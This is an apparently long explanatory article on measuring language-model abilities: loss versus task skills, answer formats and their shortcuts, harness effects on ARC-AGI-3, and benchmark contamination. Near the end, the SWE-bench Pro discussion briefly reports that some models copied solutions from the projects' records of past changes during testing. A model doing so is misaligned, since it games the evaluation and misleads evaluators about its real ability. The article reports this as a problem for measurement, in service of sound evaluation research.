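A model can also get worse at one ability while its average prediction of text improves. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, tested Pythia models at different points in training on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". A model is right if it gives "Mary", the correct next word, a higher probability than "John". The 160-million-parameter model, Pythia-160M, was right about half the time at first, only 32% of the time after 2,000 steps, and nearly always later in training. Meanwhile, its loss on a fixed sample of text fell steadily from 3.73 at step 1,000 to 2.68 at step 10,000.

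Dahiya and Blondin traced the drop to parts of the model that learn early to repeat a name from the text, while another part learns only later to suppress the name that has already occurred twice. When they replaced the output of the copying parts with an average from other sentences, the preference for "John" weakened or disappeared. Repeating a recent name is probably a good guess in most texts, so this tendency may well have lowered the average loss even though it produced wrong answers here. The probabilities involved were also small, averaging 2.4% for the wrong name and 1.2% for the right one at the lowest point.

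The drop also occurred in all nine further training runs that Dahiya and Blondin examined, which used different random starting points or a different order of the data, and in Pythia models with 410 million and 1 billion parameters. In the released models, the lowest point came within the first 3,000 of 143,000 steps, so the drop is mainly a reason for caution when judging models early in training.

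*A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models* (2020), by Jennifer Hu and colleagues, used 34 sets of grammar items to test models trained on between about 1 million and 40 million words. Models with lower perplexity did not reliably do better on grammar, and a model's design mattered more than the amount of training data. The result is now mostly of historical interest, because some of the designs represented phrase structure explicitly and all of the models learned from very little text by current standards. These differences may also explain why the result seems to conflict with the finding that Mamba and Llama follow almost the same curve.

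Design still matters for some abilities. In *Cracks in the Foundation*, Bertsch, Soldaini and colleagues (2026) trained 26 transformers with 7 to 8 billion parameters on the same 140 billion tokens in the same order. The models differed only in design details already used in well-known models, such as whether some layers could use only nearby earlier text. The researchers then trained all 26 on another 10 billion tokens of long texts to prepare them for inputs much longer than those in pretraining. Their scores on HELMET, a test of work with long documents, ranged from 29.9 to 56.4.

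Loss predicted these scores poorly. The loss at the end of pretraining accounted for 29% of their variance, and the loss at the end of training on long texts accounted for only 6%. The number of unhelpful design choices a model had, out of four, accounted for 67%. Any one of these choices usually did little harm, but several together could be very damaging.

Bertsch and colleagues' models had almost the same loss to begin with, because they had the same data and similar designs. When models differ so little, even a good measure will rank them poorly. But this can't fully explain why average loss ranked these models poorly. A version of perplexity that counts only the tokens a model needs distant text to predict agreed closely with the HELMET scores. The models' losses did differ on those tokens, but averaging over all the tokens hid the difference.

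### What happens after pretraining

Before ranking two models by loss, a developer should make sure that both learned from the same data, have gone through the same steps since pretraining, and are tested on the same held-out text, which should resemble the training data. If their tokenizers differ, she should divide each model's total loss by the length of the text in bytes or characters instead of tokens. The ranking is then a reasonable guide to average performance on short tasks, but not to performance on each individual task or to abilities that use only a few of the tokens.

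One such step is compression, which makes a model cheaper to run by storing its parameters with less precision (quantization) or setting many of them to zero (pruning). In *Damage Predicts Recovery*, Ye, Hazra and colleagues (2026) compressed Llama-3.1-8B in six ways and compared each version's perplexity on Wikipedia articles with its scores on financial tasks. Some tasks required sorting texts into categories, and others required answering questions that mostly involved calculation.

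| Version of the model | Perplexity | Average score, classification | Average score, numerical questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 7.22 | 65.4 | 62.7 |
| SmoothQuant (quantization) | 7.33 | 65.6 | 61.9 |
| GPTQ (quantization) | 7.49 | 64.7 | 57.2 |
| AWQ (quantization) | 7.62 | 64.1 | 61.0 |
| RTN (quantization) | 7.96 | 61.7 | 57.6 |
| SparseGPT (pruning) | 9.57 | 51.8 | 44.4 |
| Wanda (pruning) | 18.17 | 46.5 | 21.9 |

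Perplexity ranks the compressed versions in the same order as their classification scores. For numerical questions, it misplaces GPTQ, which has better perplexity than AWQ but scores almost four points lower. One possible reason is that GPTQ uses sample text to decide how to adjust the parameters, and in this comparison the sample also came from Wikipedia. This may have preserved the model's ability to predict encyclopedia articles better than its ability to calculate. Perplexity ranks the other five versions correctly, so it does detect severe damage. But it is unreliable for choosing between versions with similar perplexities, and it can't show that pruning with Wanda reduced the model's score on numerical questions by about two thirds but its classification score by less than a third.

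Answering a question also differs from prediction because the model has to continue from its own output, so one mistake can lead to others. When a scorer measures loss, the model sees the correct preceding text at every token, whatever it predicted before. The most damaged version hit the 2,048-token limit on about 45% of the questions, often repeating itself without reaching an answer. The uncompressed models usually hit the limit on fewer than 4%.

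Post-training further weakens the link between a model's loss on unseen text and its other abilities, because it trains the model to give useful responses rather than to predict text in general. The early GPT model that responded to a request to explain the moon landing with another request was making a sensible prediction, since such requests can appear in lists. Post-training teaches a model to give the explanation instead. Its loss on a page that lists such requests may then rise, even though it has lost no knowledge of the moon and has become more useful. Similarly, rewarding a model for correct solutions can improve its mathematics without improving its predictions of what people write. A higher loss after post-training is therefore weak evidence that a model has lost an ability, and an unchanged loss is weak evidence that it has gained none.

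Developers can avoid some of this by comparing losses before post-training. Those losses can still rank the pretrained models under the conditions above, but two models with equal losses may benefit differently from post-training. The nearest parallel is the additional training on long texts. Bertsch and colleagues gave all their models the same extra training, and the loss beforehand was still a poor guide to the results. Even after 50 billion tokens of long texts, the worst design scored below what the Llama 3 design had reached after 1 billion. None of these studies compares the same models before and after post-training on instructions and rewards, so they don't show how much of the link between loss and other abilities remains afterward.

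## How much of a score belongs to the answer format?

Average loss reflects many abilities at once, so a developer who wants to measure one usually writes test items for it and then chooses how the model should answer. The answer format can change the score by tens of percentage points, because each format requires its own skills and allows its own shortcuts for answering correctly without the tested ability. In the model of test scores described earlier, these skills and shortcuts are both part of format skill.

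### One item, four scores

*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) includes an item that tests grammatical agreement. A model that has learned English should rank "Every child has studied" above "Every child have studied". A tester can check this in at least four ways.

She can add up the log probabilities that the model gives to the tokens in each sentence and mark the item correct if the grammatical sentence has the higher total. Suppose that after "Every child" the model gives "has" a probability of 0.04 and "have" 0.002, and that it gives "studied" 0.001 after either word. Both sentences are very unlikely, but the one with "has" is 20 times as likely as the one with "have". The model needs only the skill it practised in pretraining.

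A low probability alone doesn't show that a sentence is ungrammatical. "Every child have studied" may well be more probable than "Every lutenist has perjured himself", because people seldom write about lutenists. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2025) argues that a sentence's probability depends on both its message and its grammar. This is its answer to critics who argue that if probabilities revealed grammar, a threshold should separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. We shouldn't expect a single threshold, but two sentences with the same message can still differ in probability because of their grammar.

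The tester can also show the model both sentences, numbered 1 and 2, ask which is better English, and compare the probabilities of the answers "1" and "2". The model then has to understand the question, judge the sentences and connect its judgement to a number. Many models also favour one position, so testers usually ask twice, with the sentences in both orders. Suppose a model gives "1" a probability of 0.9 when the grammatical sentence comes first and 0.8 when it comes second. It answers "1" both times, so it gets half a point if the tester marks each order separately. But the log odds in favour of the grammatical sentence are +3.17 bits in the first order and −2 bits in the second. Their average is positive, so a tester who averages them marks the item correct.

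In a multiple-choice version, the model might see "Every child ____ studied" with the options (A) have, (B) having, (C) has and (D) are, and answer with a letter. Random guessing gets a quarter of such items right on average. A model can also reject options that look odd or compare the options with one another.

Finally, the tester can have the model write the missing word. The model then gets no help from the options, but somebody has to decide which answers to accept, since "had" is as grammatical as "has".

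| Format | How the tester computes the score | What else the model needs | What can help without the ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of two sentences | Higher total log probability wins | Almost nothing | Differences in length or word frequency |
| Asking which is better | Higher probability of "1" or "2", in both orders | Understanding the question, linking a judgement to a number | A guess, right half the time |
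| Multiple choice by letter | Most probable letter, or the letter the model writes | Linking an answer to a letter | Clues in the options, a guess |
| Free writing | A person or program checks the answer | Following the instruction, wording the answer acceptably | A lenient marker |

### Long answers and equivalent wordings

Comparing probabilities is harder when the answers differ by more than one word. In the cloze passage about Nora, who gives back the trumpet her brother lent her, a tester might ask what she gave back. Suppose the model gives each of the two tokens in "the money" a probability of 0.3, and each of the six tokens in "the trumpet he had lent her" a probability of 0.5. The total log probabilities are −3.5 and −6 bits, so the wrong answer scores higher because it is shorter. *Length normalisation* divides each total by the number of tokens. The averages are −1.7 and −1.0 bits,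 so the right answer scores higher.

Averages can have the opposite bias, because the later words of a phrase are usually easier to predict than the first, which raises the average for long answers. Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* on HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the most sensible continuation of a short text. When scored by averages, Llama 3.2 1B chose correctly 72% of the time if the right answer was the longest option and 59% of the time if it wasn't. Averaging over bytes instead of tokens did not remove the relation with length.

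A right answer's probability can also be split among equivalent wordings. The model might give "the trumpet" a probability of 0.30, "his trumpet" 0.20, "her brother's trumpet" 0.15 and "the money" 0.35. The right answers total 0.65, but a tester who compares only "the trumpet" with "the money" will mark the model wrong. She could add up the probabilities of all the acceptable wordings, but most questions have too many to list. Multiple choice avoids the problem by giving each option a single letter, which is a large part of its appeal.

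### When the question is harder than the task

Hu and Levy compared direct probabilities with three styles of prompt on four tasks. The models had to predict the last word of a sentence, choose the more plausible of two last words (an archer released the "arrow" or the "interview"), judge the grammar of one sentence at a time, or choose the better of two sentences. The six models were three versions of Google's Flan-T5, with 80 million to 3 billion parameters, and three of OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 models.

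Measuring the model's probabilities directly nearly always gave the best results. For grammar, prompts that showed both sentences together worked better than prompts that asked about one at a time. Prompted answers correlated more weakly with the model's probabilities as the task and prompt became less like next-word prediction. Hu and Levy concluded that a wrong answer to a prompt cannot prove that a model lacks a piece of grammatical knowledge. They suggested that a model's probabilities reflect its competence, while its prompted answers reflect its performance.

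A small test in Mandarin gave the opposite result. When GPT-3.5 compared pairs of sentences, it was right on 60% of the items when scored by its probabilities and 80% when scored by its prompted answers. Hu and Levy suggest that a model built mainly for English may judge a Chinese sentence poorly without context, and that the Chinese prompt supplied some context.

Developmental psychologists have long faced the same difficulty with children. Babies of six to nine months look towards an object when they hear its name, long before they can say the word. An experimenter who accepted only spoken answers would conclude that they knew no words. Psychologists use the term *task demands* for what a test requires beyond the ability it is meant to measure. For a child, these may include remembering several facts, holding back a tempting response or understanding the question.

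Removing task demands differs from making a test easier. In an arithmetic test, larger numbers make the arithmetic harder. Turning the sums into stories adds a reading demand, even if the arithmetic stays the same.

Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, predicted that these demands would lower scores more for weaker models, as they do for younger children. They tested 13 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and no training after pretraining. On two tasks, they compared having the model write the answer with having it choose between given answers. One task was to continue a pattern of digits. The other was to solve trick problems, such as finding the price of a coat if a chair and a coat cost $13 together and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. (The coat costs $1.50, not the tempting $3.) On two more tasks, they compared asking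 the model for an answer in a prompt with directly measuring the probabilities it assigned. These tasks used final words from LAMBADA and pairs of sentences that differ in grammar.

For three of the tasks, they measured the gap between formats in *log odds*, the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. Log odds are useful here because percentages bunch together near 100. A fall from 90% to 70% is 1.35 in natural log odds, and a fall from 99% to 97% is almost as large, at 1.12. So if a gap shrinks in log odds, it is not just because both scores are approaching the maximum.

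The gap was smaller for larger models on all four tasks. The trend was statistically significant for word prediction (p = 0.005), digit patterns (p = 0.009) and, only just, grammar (p = 0.046), but not for the trick problems. The Pythia and OLMo models scored near chance on the grammar prompts at every size, so their gap hardly changed with size. Hu and Frank also followed OLMo 7B through training. Its ability to predict the last word appeared early in its probabilities but improved more gradually in its answers to prompts.

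The results for written answers are harder to interpret than those for grammar. A model that guesses between two answers will be right half the time, but a model that writes its own answer will almost never be right by luck. Guessing therefore explains part of the gap between the two scores, so not all of it reflects hidden ability. In the grammar test, guessing gives 50% in both formats, so it can't explain the difference.

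The parallel with children also has limits. A child has to plan mouth movements to speak, whereas producing text is what a language model already does. Hu and Frank themselves say that a small language model is not a model of a young child.

### Prompts can overtake probabilities

Both studies used models that are now old and small, and newer results change the recommendation. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested 21 models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters on pairs of sentences. Models with fewer than 70 billion parameters did better when the researchers compared the probabilities the models gave the two sentences, and larger models did better when asked about the sentences.

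The two methods often disagreed about which items a model got right, with a Cohen's kappa of only about 0.25 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). If a model got 90% of the items right by each method, the methods would agree on 82% of items by chance and on about 86% with a kappa of 0.25. Song and colleagues also found that a model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than would be expected from how well they matched the probabilities of similar models. A model may therefore use different knowledge to answer questions about grammar than it uses to write.

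The most recent comparison, *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (Pasternak, 2026), studied how emphasis depends on context. If someone asks who Phil gave a book to, "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR" is a good reply, while "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator" is odd. Pasternak wrote 282 such pairs, marked the emphasis in eight ways, including capitals, bold and italics, and tested 17 models with 0.6 to 35 billion parameters.

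Scoring by probabilities gave better results than chance in every model and better results than prompting in the smaller ones. But with the best prompt, Gemma 4 31B chose the right sentence 95.3% of the time, far above its result from probabilities. Prompts that showed one sentence at a time and asked for "yes" or "no" generally worked worse than prompts that showed both sentences.

Pasternak's explanation is that models rarely emphasise a word unprompted. Both sentences in a pair are then improbable for a reason unrelated to context, which makes the comparison noisy. When the question includes the sentences, the model can answer correctly even if it would be unlikely to write them.

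He tested this by replacing the usual marks around the emphasised word with random strings of symbols, which a model would be even less likely to produce. Accuracy fell more when measured by probabilities than when the model was asked to choose between two sentences. The number of cases in which asking for a choice significantly beat using probabilities rose from five to twelve. The explanation's prediction therefore held, though only for one kind of sentence.

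Neither format consistently does better at isolating the ability being tested. Measuring probabilities places the fewest demands on a weak model, but the probabilities also reflect how likely the model is to write in a certain style. Outside testers cannot compare the two formats on many commercial models because they lack access to the necessary probabilities. OpenAI removed that access for one of its GPT-3.5 models two days before a conference accepted Hu and Levy's paper.

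### Right answers without the question

A format can also raise a score. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, gave four models the options from three multiple-choice tests but left out the questions. In 11 of the 12 pairings of model and test, the model did significantly better than it would have by always choosing the letter that was most often correct. LLaMA-2 70B did best on HellaSwag, where it chose the correct one of four options 58.5% of the time.

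Balepur and colleagues checked whether the models had memorised the tests by showing them each question with the correct answer repeated in all four positions. Only a model that remembered the correct answer's original letter could do better than guessing, and the models almost never did. Preferences for particular answers could not explain every result either, because the models often did worse when they saw the options one at a time. They seem to have compared the options, as a pupil might pick the one even number when the other three are odd.

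Some of the successes may have involved reasoning. Balepur and colleagues asked the models to guess the missing question and then answer it. They examined 43 cases in which LLaMA-2 chose the right answer to a science item and invented a question that one of the options answered. In 42% of these, the invented question meant the same as the original. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) examined the written reasoning of 12 newer models and also found that they sometimes recalled facts or eliminated options and sometimes used shallow cues. For example, one model picked the only item that didn't belong in a kitchen.

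Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, looked for clues to the right answer in the options themselves, including clues that models may not normally use. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right option without seeing the question, then tested it on items it had not trained on. The last column below estimates how often it found a clue, assuming it guessed at random when it found none.

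| Test | Chance | Correct without the question | Share of items with a usable clue |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% | 19% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% | 34% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% | 27% |
| TruthfulQA v2 | 50% | 83% | 66% |
| HellaSwag | 25% | 87% | 83% |
| GoldenSwag | 25% | 93% | 91% |

Adding options did not solve the problem. MMLU-Pro has ten options where MMLU has four, but a language model wrote the extra wrong ones, and these were apparently easier to tell from the right answers. GoldenSwag is a selection from HellaSwag that was supposed to have fewer such clues. Without the special training, Qwen3-4B got 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone, so the 41% figure does not apply to ordinary models. A model that can see the question may not use the clues at all.

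### What HellaSwag measures

*HellaSwag* (2019) shows where such clues come from. In one example, a woman chases a dog around outside, trying to give it a bath, and the sensible continuation is that she gets it wet and it runs away again. The right continuations came from video descriptions and how-to articles, while an early GPT model wrote the wrong ones. *HellaSwag* selected wrong endings that models of the time found hard to detect but people would find absurd.

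Chizhov and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash to look for faults in all 10,042 public test items and compared a sample of its results with people's judgements. Gemini found grammar or spelling mistakes in the wrong endings of 69% of the items and in the right endings of 24%. It also flagged highly implausible wrong endings in 85%, including one about choosing between "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl" car seats. Llama 3.2 1B chose the right ending for 62% of all items and 65% of those with mistakes in the wrong endings, which implies about 55% for the rest.

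Flaws in the items can also lower a score. About 8% of them had more than one correct ending, so a model could lose points for choosing a sensible one.

When Chizhov and colleagues removed the opening text or replaced it with meaningless filler, about 68% of the models' choices did not change. This figure includes wrong answers that stayed wrong, so it sounds worse than it is. The breakdown for two larger models, each scored in two formats, is more informative.

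| Model and format | Correct with the opening text | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B, comparing probabilities | 84% | 62% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B, choosing a numbered option | 92% | 70% |
| OLMo 2 32B, comparing probabilities | 87% | 65% |
| OLMo 2 32B, choosing a numbered option | 86% | 50% |

The models do use the opening text, which adds 22 to 36 percentage points to their scores. But most of each score remains without it, and common sense about what happens next can't explain those answers if the model doesn't know what happened first. The format alone also changes which model scores higher. OLMo leads Qwen by three points when the tester compares probabilities, but Qwen leads by six when the models choose a numbered option.

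### Comparing choices with written answers

Chandak and colleagues propose *answer matching* as a replacement for multiple choice. The model writes an answer without seeing any options, and a second model checks whether it means the same as a reference answer. The second model only has to recognise that "her brother's trumpet" and "the trumpet" are the same answer, without solving the problem itself.

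The researchers tested this on difficult problems from MATH, whose written answers a program can check by fixed rules. They measured how well several ways of grading Qwen2.5-7B agreed with the program's verdicts, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Multiple choice scored only 0.26, and 85% of its errors gave credit for a problem the model could not solve in writing. Answer matching, in which a second model compares the response with a reference answer, scored 0.97, even when the second model had only 1.7 billion parameters. A much larger model that judged the answers without a reference scored 0.72.

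These numbers come from using written answers as the standard, so they show that multiple choice is a poor measure of the ability to produce a solution. Someone who wants to know whether a model can recognise a solution might still prefer multiple choice. Matching also requires a question with a definite answer. For example, if the task is to draw any network that contains a loop, a correct drawing may look nothing like the reference.

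When a model chooses the right answer but can't write it, Hu and Frank infer that the demands of writing concealed an ability, while Chandak and colleagues infer that the model used a shortcut to choose. Both can be right about the items they tested. Giving the model the options without the question helps to distinguish these explanations. If it does no better than chance, clues in the options are a less likely explanation for its success.

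A tester can also change when the options appear. Given the options 4, 5, 6 and 7, a model can solve $x^3 + x = 222$ just by trying each one until it finds that 6 works. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025) compared five ways of presenting questions, using 27 models and 15 tests. Multiple-choice scores remained a good guide to how models perform without options if the models did their written reasoning only before they saw the options.

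### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

Even the most capable systems, which no longer struggle to understand questions, can score very differently depending on how a tester runs them. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to explore, work out the goal and the rules, and then plan. A model plays through a *harness*, software that shows it the state of the game, passes on its moves and determines what it can remember between moves. The score also depends on how many moves the model needs compared with people, so a score of 60% doesn't mean that it solved 60% of the games.

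In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The Standard harness is the same for every developer's models and carries forward only the notes a model writes. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's own features, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense long histories. The two scores also come from different settings for how much the model reasons.

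| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

One reading is that the Standard harness imposes a task demand and the lower score underestimates the model. OpenAI had already argued this about an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and deleted the oldest part of the history once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, so the model had to work out the game repeatedly. Keeping its reasoning and summarising the history raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an obvious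 interest in the higher number, but it also uses these settings in its products.

The table fits this reading fairly well. Reasoning effort hardly affects the score with the Provider Adapter, but with the Standard harness the score falls steeply as effort decreases from max to low, much as task demands lowered performance more for Hu and Frank's weaker models. The higher score with no reasoning doesn't fit the pattern.

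The other reading is that deciding what to write down is part of the ability, and the Provider Adapter removes that part of the test. ARC Prize holds that a future system with general intelligence should be able to solve the games under the standard conditions, and that a shared harness allows a fair comparison between developers. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports, including its own, compare Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra's score with that harness is 62.7%.

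Even that comparison shows a very large improvement between models under the same conditions, so TNW's headline overstates the harness's effect. The Provider Adapter is a closer match for comparing models with people, because people remember what they were thinking a moment ago when they play the games. The Standard harness is better for ranking models from different developers, because it keeps one developer's memory features from affecting the scores. ARC Prize now reports both scores and does not claim that either shows general intelligence.

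### What a failure or a success supports

Before attributing a failure to the target ability, the tester needs evidence that the model can handle the format. She could use the same prompt with trivial content, such as asking which of two numbered sentences contains the word "dog". If the model gets these questions right but fails to choose correctly between "has" and "have", the format is probably not the obstacle. If it fails at both tasks, she has learned little about its grammar, though the failure may still matter to someone who plans to use the model in that format.

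A correct answer is evidence of an ability only to the extent that the tester can rule out other ways of getting it. One way to check is to score a model separately on the items it got wrong without the question, which on HellaSwag is the opening text. With answers scored by their probabilities, Qwen 2.5 32B got about 60% of the items it had missed right once it saw the opening text, and Llama 3.2 1B got just over a third. These scores are much lower than the models' full scores of 84% and 62%, partly because the items with the most obvious clues are gone, but they are better evidence that a model can work out what happens next.

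## What does a score mean once a model has practised for the test?

Suppose a model gets 40% of 1,000 arithmetic word problems right, and the developer's next version gets 52%. The gain may come from contamination, meaning that some of the problems and their answers were in the new version's training data. If 200 of them were, and the new version gets all of those right and still solves 40% of the other 800, it scores 52%. The developer might instead have trained the new version on thousands of other word problems, which is called *training on the test task*, so that it got better at picking out the relevant numbers and stating the answer in the required form. Or the new version may have become better at arithmetic in general, including in invoices and recipes.

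The score on the original test is the same in all three cases, but scores on other tests would differ.

| What the new version gained | Original test | New word problems | Arithmetic in other kinds of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Answers to 200 of the test problems | 52% | 40% | 40% |
| Practice with word problems | 52% | 52% | 40% |
| Better arithmetic | 52% | 52% | 52% |

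Real cases are less clear-cut, because practice with word problems probably teaches some arithmetic too, just as people who prepare for a test may learn some of its subject.

### Seeing the items

The simplest check for contamination is to write new items and see whether the score drops. GSM8K is a widely used set of primary-school word problems. In 2024, researchers at Scale AI commissioned GSM1k, about a thousand new problems that matched GSM8K in style and difficulty. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, which suggests that they had partly memorised the old ones. The leading models of the time scored about the same on both sets.

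New items are harder to produce when each one comes from a real project. SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, has 500 problems from public Python projects, each based on a fault that somebody reported and a programmer later fixed. The model gets the report and the code from before the fix, and has to write its own fix. It succeeds if its code passes tests that it cannot see. Both the faults and the fixes are on the public web, where AI developers collect training data.

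OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having engineers remove faulty problems from an older benchmark. In the six months to early 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines whether the remaining failures were due to the models' limitations or flaws in the test. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts.

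They found serious flaws in 59.4% of these, or 82 problems. Most often, the hidden tests required a detail that a correct solution does not need. One problem is to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints, but its tests look for a function called "get_annotation", which the problem never mentions. A programmer who fixes the fault but chooses another name will fail. In other cases, the tests checked for features that the problem didn't describe. For example, one description covers a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests come from a fix for three faults.

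The 59.4% is the share of flawed problems among those the engineers reviewed, not across the whole benchmark, as The Decoder reported. They reviewed only problems that o3 often failed, where flaws are likely to be more common. The 82 flawed problems make up 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. If no model could pass those 82 without inside knowledge, and the other problems are sound, a model without such knowledge could score at most about 84%. The best models were already close to that.

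Contamination gives a model inside knowledge, so it helps most with flawed problems. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, which comes from the Django project, the hidden tests require a parameter called "edit_only" that the description does not explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning mentioned that Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1. The 31 problems make up 6.2% of the test, slightly more than the total improvement over the previous six months, though OpenAI does not show that the model solved all of them from memory.

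OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about every problem, over 15 turns each, to see whether they could recall details they had not been told. Given only a problem's identification number, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the description and the fix. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted, word for word, a comment and several lines of code that another fix had deleted. This second example is weaker evidence than it looks, because those lines were in the project's public code before the fix, and a model taking the test sees that code anyway.

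All three models had memorised something about some of the problems. OpenAI also reports that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen, but does not estimate how many points this added to their scores. The Decoder suggests that OpenAI may have had a commercial motive for the announcement, since contamination can make rival models, especially open ones, look better. But OpenAI's evidence counts against its own model too, and anyone can check the flawed tests.

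OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, where the same questioning had revealed fewer and milder cases. A later OpenAI analysis, which led the company to withdraw that recommendation, reported that the best score on the benchmark's 731 public problems had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes. Like contamination, copying during the test can raise a model's score without any improvement in its programming. Better programming probably explains some of the 57-point rise, but we can't assume it explains all of it.

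### Why contamination is hard to rule out

A developer who has the training data can search it for the test items. For example, *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compares 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 items from 12 groups of benchmarks. One method searches for identical stretches of text and another for texts that are nearly the same. A third checks whether two tasks have the same meaning, which can catch a problem about 14 chairs at £23 each rewritten as one about a café buying fourteen £23 stools.

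That comparison involves about five million pairs of texts, which a computer can manage. Comparing meanings across trillions of words of pretraining text would take far more computation, so developers have reason to rely on simpler searches for matching strings. *BAITBENCH* (2026) cites research showing that such searches miss paraphrased test items. Items can also enter the training data through other datasets built from the benchmark. And a search of the data for one stage of training doesn't cover the data used in earlier stages.

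Outsiders usually can't search a model's training data, so they look for signs in its behaviour that it has seen the test. They can ask it to recite test items, as OpenAI did, or use a statistical test. Oren and colleagues (2024) compare the probability a model gives to a benchmark's items in their published order with the probability it gives to the same items shuffled. A model that has never seen the benchmark should not systematically give the published order a higher probability.

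A positive result shows that the model saw the material, but it doesn't show that the score is too high. *Evaluating the fairness of task-adaptive pretraining on unlabeled test data* (Dubey, 2024) tested whether seeing the material inflates scores, using 25 tasks of sorting texts into categories. Some copies of BERT and GPT-2 first trained on up to 500 texts from the test, without the correct categories. Others trained on the same number of similar texts from outside the test. All the copies then learned the task from the same labelled examples.

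The extra reading raised average accuracy by 2 to 6 percentage points, depending on the model and the amount of data. Using texts from the test instead of similar texts changed the average by less than half a point in either direction. A larger model, Mistral 7B, also showed no detectable gain from reading the test's own questions. Yet when Dubey applied the test by Oren and colleagues to one of the tasks, it flagged the model that had read the questions (p = 0.015) but not the model that had read similar texts (p = 0.33).

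The detector correctly identified exposure, but the exposure had not inflated the scores. This result covers small amounts of text without answers, so it is weak evidence that scores on SWE-bench, where the fixes are public, are not inflated.

A negative result is harder to interpret. Suppose a model has seen 20 of a benchmark's problems, and questioning has a 5% chance of revealing each one. The chance of finding none is $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%. A model may also benefit from an item it cannot recite. Finding nothing makes contamination less likely, but how much less depends on how well the method finds items that testers know a model has seen. Testers don't need to search if they use items written after training ended, but the model may still have practised the same type of item.

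### Practising the item type

*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) does not treat practising for a benchmark as cheating. Some developers include instructions and answers in pretraining, and others rewrite part of their text as questions and answers. The developers of Gemma and Llama 3 chose their mixtures of training data partly by which ones led to better benchmark scores. Any of these methods can prepare a model well for a benchmark without training it on any of the benchmark's items.

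Technical reports began to mention these practices in late 2023, so Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues divided 56 pretrained models into those trained before and after November 2023. They compared the two groups at equal *compute*, the amount of calculation that went into pretraining, using the model

$$A = \alpha \max(0, \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r + \epsilon.$$

Here $A$ is accuracy, $C$ is compute, $r$ is the score from guessing and $\epsilon$ is random error. Accuracy stays at the guessing level until $\log C$ reaches $c_e$, then rises at a rate of $\alpha$. $N$ is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so $\theta$ is the newer models' advantage at equal compute. This advantage was 7 percentage points on the multiple-choice exam MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

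The researchers then gave every model the same further training, or *fine-tuning*. They used about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests for MMLU, and about 600,000 mathematics problems from two other collections for GSM8K. Older models, which had often scored no better than guessing, improved much more than newer ones, and the newer models' advantage disappeared.

To check this explanation, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues created a similar gap on purpose. They fine-tuned some copies of the older models and left others untouched. The fine-tuned copies scored 8.6 points higher on MMLU and 22.3 points higher on GSM8K. When both sets of copies received the full training, the gap fell to 0.6 points on each test.

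They also changed the answer format. ARC-Challenge (the set of hard school science questions) and HellaSwag are usually scored by comparing the probabilities a model gives to the possible answers. Newer models had no significant advantage when scored that way, but they did have one when the same items were presented as lettered multiple-choice questions.

| Test and format | Gap at equal compute, in points | Gap after the same fine-tuning |
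|---|---|---|
| MMLU, lettered options | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| MMLU, comparing probabilities | 0.8 | not reported |
| ARC-Challenge, lettered options | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| ARC-Challenge, comparing probabilities | 0.1 | not reported |
| HellaSwag, lettered options | 11.4 | 0.9 |
| HellaSwag, comparing probabilities | 1.2 | not reported |
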